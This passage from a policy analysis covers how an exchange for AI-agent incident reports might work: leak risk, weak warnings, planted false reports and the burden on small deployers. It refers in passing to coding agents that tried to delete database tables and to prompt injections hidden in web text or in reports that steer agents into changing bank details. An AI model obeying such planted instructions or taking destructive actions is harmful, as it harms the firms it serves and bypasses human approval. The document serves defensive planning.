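It is unclear whether CISA's programme prevents attacks. Auditors asked 135 participants for feedback, and only ten replied, all of them private organisations. The participants the auditors interviewed called the programme useful, but the firms that replied are probably among the more satisfied. CISA spends about $1 million a month on the programme, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024.

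An exchange for agents could easily become just as dependent on a few contributors. If one large developer or security company supplied most of SAFE's reports, its departure could leave the exchange nearly empty. SAFE could judge its success better by tracking how many members had changed a control because of a warning than by counting reports.

### What separates learning from collecting reports

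*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from case studies of reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It doesn't test statistically which designs reduce accidents. It excludes security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so its lessons apply most directly when an agent malfunctions by itself, as when the coding agents tried to delete database tables.

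One of its main findings is that few systems both help an industry learn and hold firms accountable, because the two goals require opposite designs. Legal protection seems to encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare workers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports, though their actual behaviour might differ.

Protection isn't enough by itself. The Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's confidential system, and NASA ran both, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. In aviation, the regulator had involved the industry from the start, and the system regularly sent back information about hazards. These differences may explain the different outcomes, but two cases are too few to prove it.

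SAFE looks more like the railway scheme in this respect. Its members would be competing companies without a shared regulator, and the largest developers haven't joined the alliance that drafted it. A member that reports an incident and hears nothing back would have little reason to report the next one.

Reports also have to lead to action. In mature reporting systems, staff investigate each report, group it with similar cases, choose a remedy and check whether it worked. Public AI incident databases mostly stop after collecting and classifying cases.

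Collecting reports from several sources gives a fuller picture of incidents than relying on one. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife estimated that the US aviation regulator's systems captured 91 per cent of collisions. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. One group of employees supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added details to another 7 per cent that other sources had also reported. For an agent incident, the deployer knows what permissions the agent had, the developer may have the model's logs, and the victim may have the only evidence of harm.

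### When a warning leaks

A warning about a flaw can help attackers if it reaches them before the exposed firms have acted. The danger is greatest when no attacker knows about the flaw yet, for example after a near miss.

Suppose that 50 firms share such a flaw, and that there is a 20 per cent chance that an attacker will discover it independently and reach them all. If nobody shares anything, the expected number of firms harmed is 10. Now suppose that one firm warns a group containing 20 of the 50, and that all 20 repair the flaw before any leak. If L is the chance of a leak, attackers learn of the flaw with probability 1 − 0.8(1 − L), and 30 firms are still exposed:

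Expected number harmed = 30 × [1 − 0.8(1 − L)]

With no chance of a leak, the number falls from 10 to 6. It returns to 10 when L is about 17 per cent, and beyond that the warning does more harm than good. If the group contains only four of the 50 firms, as in the earlier example of the retail ISAC, that threshold is about 2 per cent. The group's members benefit either way, but a leak harms the firms outside it, so a group that considers only its own members may take too little care to prevent leaks.

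Sharing a warning with a larger group protects more firms but makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the warning, independently of the others, it will leak from a group of 20 about 2 per cent of the time and from a group of 4,000, the size of the pandemic coalition, about 98 per cent of the time.

In ordinary software, the usual remedy is to tell the supplier about a flaw first and publish the details once a fix is ready. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang tested part of this in 2006 with records of attacks on decoy computers. When a supplier released a fix for a flaw that had been secret, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. Attacks probably jumped because a fix shows attackers where to look, so holding back the details helps only if firms install the fix quickly. The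 decoys recorded attempted attacks rather than losses.

That remedy works for a defective connector, but the retailer's risky permissions have no fix to wait for. In that case, it is better to share the conditions and the defence but withhold the working attack. A thief learns little from "Require a phone call before any change of bank details", whereas the exact hidden sentence could save the thief hours of work. But recipients can't run a realistic test without that sentence. An exchange could give it only to members who need it for testing, though no study seems to have measured how well this partial secrecy works.

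The risk of a leak does not justify much delay in sharing information about an attack that is already under way. The attacker already knows the method, so a leak would help only imitators.

### Too many weak warnings

An exchange could easily receive more near-miss reports than its staff can read. According to one healthcare estimate cited in the review of nine industries, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If SAFE had 120 members with two harmful incidents each per year, that ratio would mean up to 72,000 near misses a year, or almost 200 a day.

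Weak warnings cost recipients money too. In the earlier example, a £2,000 check was worthwhile if the firm had at least a 5 per cent chance of being exposed. At a correlation of 0.5, a genuine warning implied a 51 per cent chance, so the check is worthwhile even if only one warning in ten is genuine. At a correlation of 0.1, a genuine warning implies an 11.8 per cent chance, so about 42 per cent of warnings must be genuine for the check to be worthwhile. Firms with little in common therefore need much better filtering than firms that run the same software.

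*A different cup of TI?* includes interviews with 14 professionals who buy commercial threat intelligence. They cared less about missing some threats than about saving their analysts' time, and they preferred smaller, carefully selected sources to large, noisy ones. The sample is small and mostly Dutch, but any deployer with only one or two people to read alerts would face the same pressure to save time.

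Clear reporting thresholds are the standard remedy. When thresholds are vague, cautious firms may report everything while others find reasons to report nothing. When US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that the problems concerned safety, and one of them later recalled cars for a problem it had said was not a safety issue.

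Another remedy is to filter in stages, as the nuclear industry does. National systems collect reports and pass on to the international system only those with lessons for other countries. This has worked administratively, but the review does not compare accident rates with and without it. An agent exchange could similarly let each industry's ISAC handle routine cases and forward new types of failure. However, as the pandemic coalition shows, a filter that passes only threats experts already recognise will discard the most useful warnings.

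### Reports planted by attackers

An attacker could also join an exchange and submit false reports. A fake indicator might lead firms to block a competitor's website or a service they depend on. Accidental errors could have the same effect. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in threat feeds, and a firm that automatically blocked every listed address could have cut its own programmers off from GitHub.

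Fake reports about agents could be more dangerous, because a recipient may act on the text as well as the indicators. For example, a thief could recommend, as a defence, that firms confirm changes to bank details by calling a number the thief controls. The report could also contain a hidden instruction for any AI system that reads it, as a trace can.

There is little direct evidence about how often attackers try this. *Helping hands* mentions hostile members as a risk of letting the whole coalition check submissions, but doesn't report a case. The coalition verified the identities of more than 100 volunteers through their social media profiles before admitting them to its private channels. This would discourage casual troublemakers, but a determined attacker could build a convincing profile.

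Verifying senders makes anonymity harder. According to the review of nine industries, anonymous reports may be less reliable, and investigators can't easily follow them up. Confidential reporting is a reasonable compromise because the exchange knows who sent the report but other members don't.

Recipients can protect themselves by treating each report as untrusted text. As with a trace, any model that reads a report should have no access to live systems, and an employee should approve changes to real controls. Firms can also keep a list of essential services that no outside warning may block automatically. These precautions follow from how the attacks would work, but they slow the response, and nobody seems to have tested them in an exchange for agent incidents.

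### False confidence

A firm might spend less on its own security because it expects others to warn it. In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, this does no harm, because the shared information is as good as the work it replaces.

A small loss of care can cancel the benefit of a feed that stops few attacks. Suppose a firm's own controls stop 80 per cent of attacks, and a feed stops 2 per cent of the rest, which is close to the coverage that Li and colleagues found for scanning. Together they stop 80.4 per cent. If the firm then relaxes and its own controls stop only 79 per cent, the total falls to about 79.4 per cent, which is less than the firm stopped without the feed. A warning about a shared root cause could stop far more than 2 per cent of the remaining attacks, so the firm could relax a little more and still be better off.

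Relying on a single source adds to the risk. A firm that relied on CISA's automated service in 2021 would have received about 92 per cent fewer indicators the next year, through no decision of its own. It would have been wrong to treat the drop as a sign that attacks had become rarer.

The obvious remedy is for firms to keep testing their agents whether or not warnings arrive, and to measure an exchange by what it adds to their own controls. The support for this is mostly theoretical, and none of the measurements above shows whether firms become less careful after joining an exchange.

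### Can small deployers act on what they receive?

Many of the indicators that CISA's service distributes need further checking before anyone can use them. HSToday, describing the 2022 audit, reports that some federal agencies could filter out the weaker ones, but other recipients might lack the expertise or tools. A small retailer would almost certainly be in the second group, so it would still have to pay an analyst even though the service is free.

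The fixed cost of checking makes this worse for smaller firms. The £2,000 check made sense for a retailer that could lose £40,000, but if a smaller firm's agent could lose only £4,000, the check would be worth its cost only if the firm had at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed. Even at a correlation of 0.5, a genuine warning barely brings the chance up to that level, and if one warning in ten were doubtful, the chance would fall below it. The smaller firm could then rationally ignore most of the warnings it received.

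The cost per firm falls if a supplier acts for all its customers. Suppose a harness supplier spends the same £2,000 once to check and correct a default setting that 100 small firms share. The cost is £20 per firm, and none of them needs to read the warning.

The pandemic coalition offers some evidence that this route works. Quad9 is a free service that looks up web addresses and blocks malicious ones. At its lowest point before 6 May 2020, it blocked 30 per cent of the domains on the coalition's list. It then began to use the list and blocked almost all of them. Its users got the extra protection without joining the coalition or changing anything. Blocking a domain is much simpler than changing an agent's permissions, though, and a harness supplier that switched off a permission for everyone could stop some customers' agents from doing their jobs.

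More capable defensive tools might help small firms act for themselves. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter about the growing danger of AI-enabled attacks. They asked governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments access to defensive AI, according to *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing* (Coker, 2026). Many of the signatories sell such tools, so they would benefit if governments agreed. The tools could plausibly read a technical warning, compare it with a firm's settings and suggest a change in plain language. But someone at the firm would still have to decide whether the change was safe, and the letter's request covers public services rather than ordinary retailers.

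For now, a small deployer will probably gain most from a warning with one simple instruction, such as to turn off its agent's permission to edit bank details. The owner can do that in a few minutes without knowing what a prompt injection is. A larger firm can also use the trace, the test and the success rate, so an exchange that sends everyone the same technical report will mainly help firms that already have security teams.
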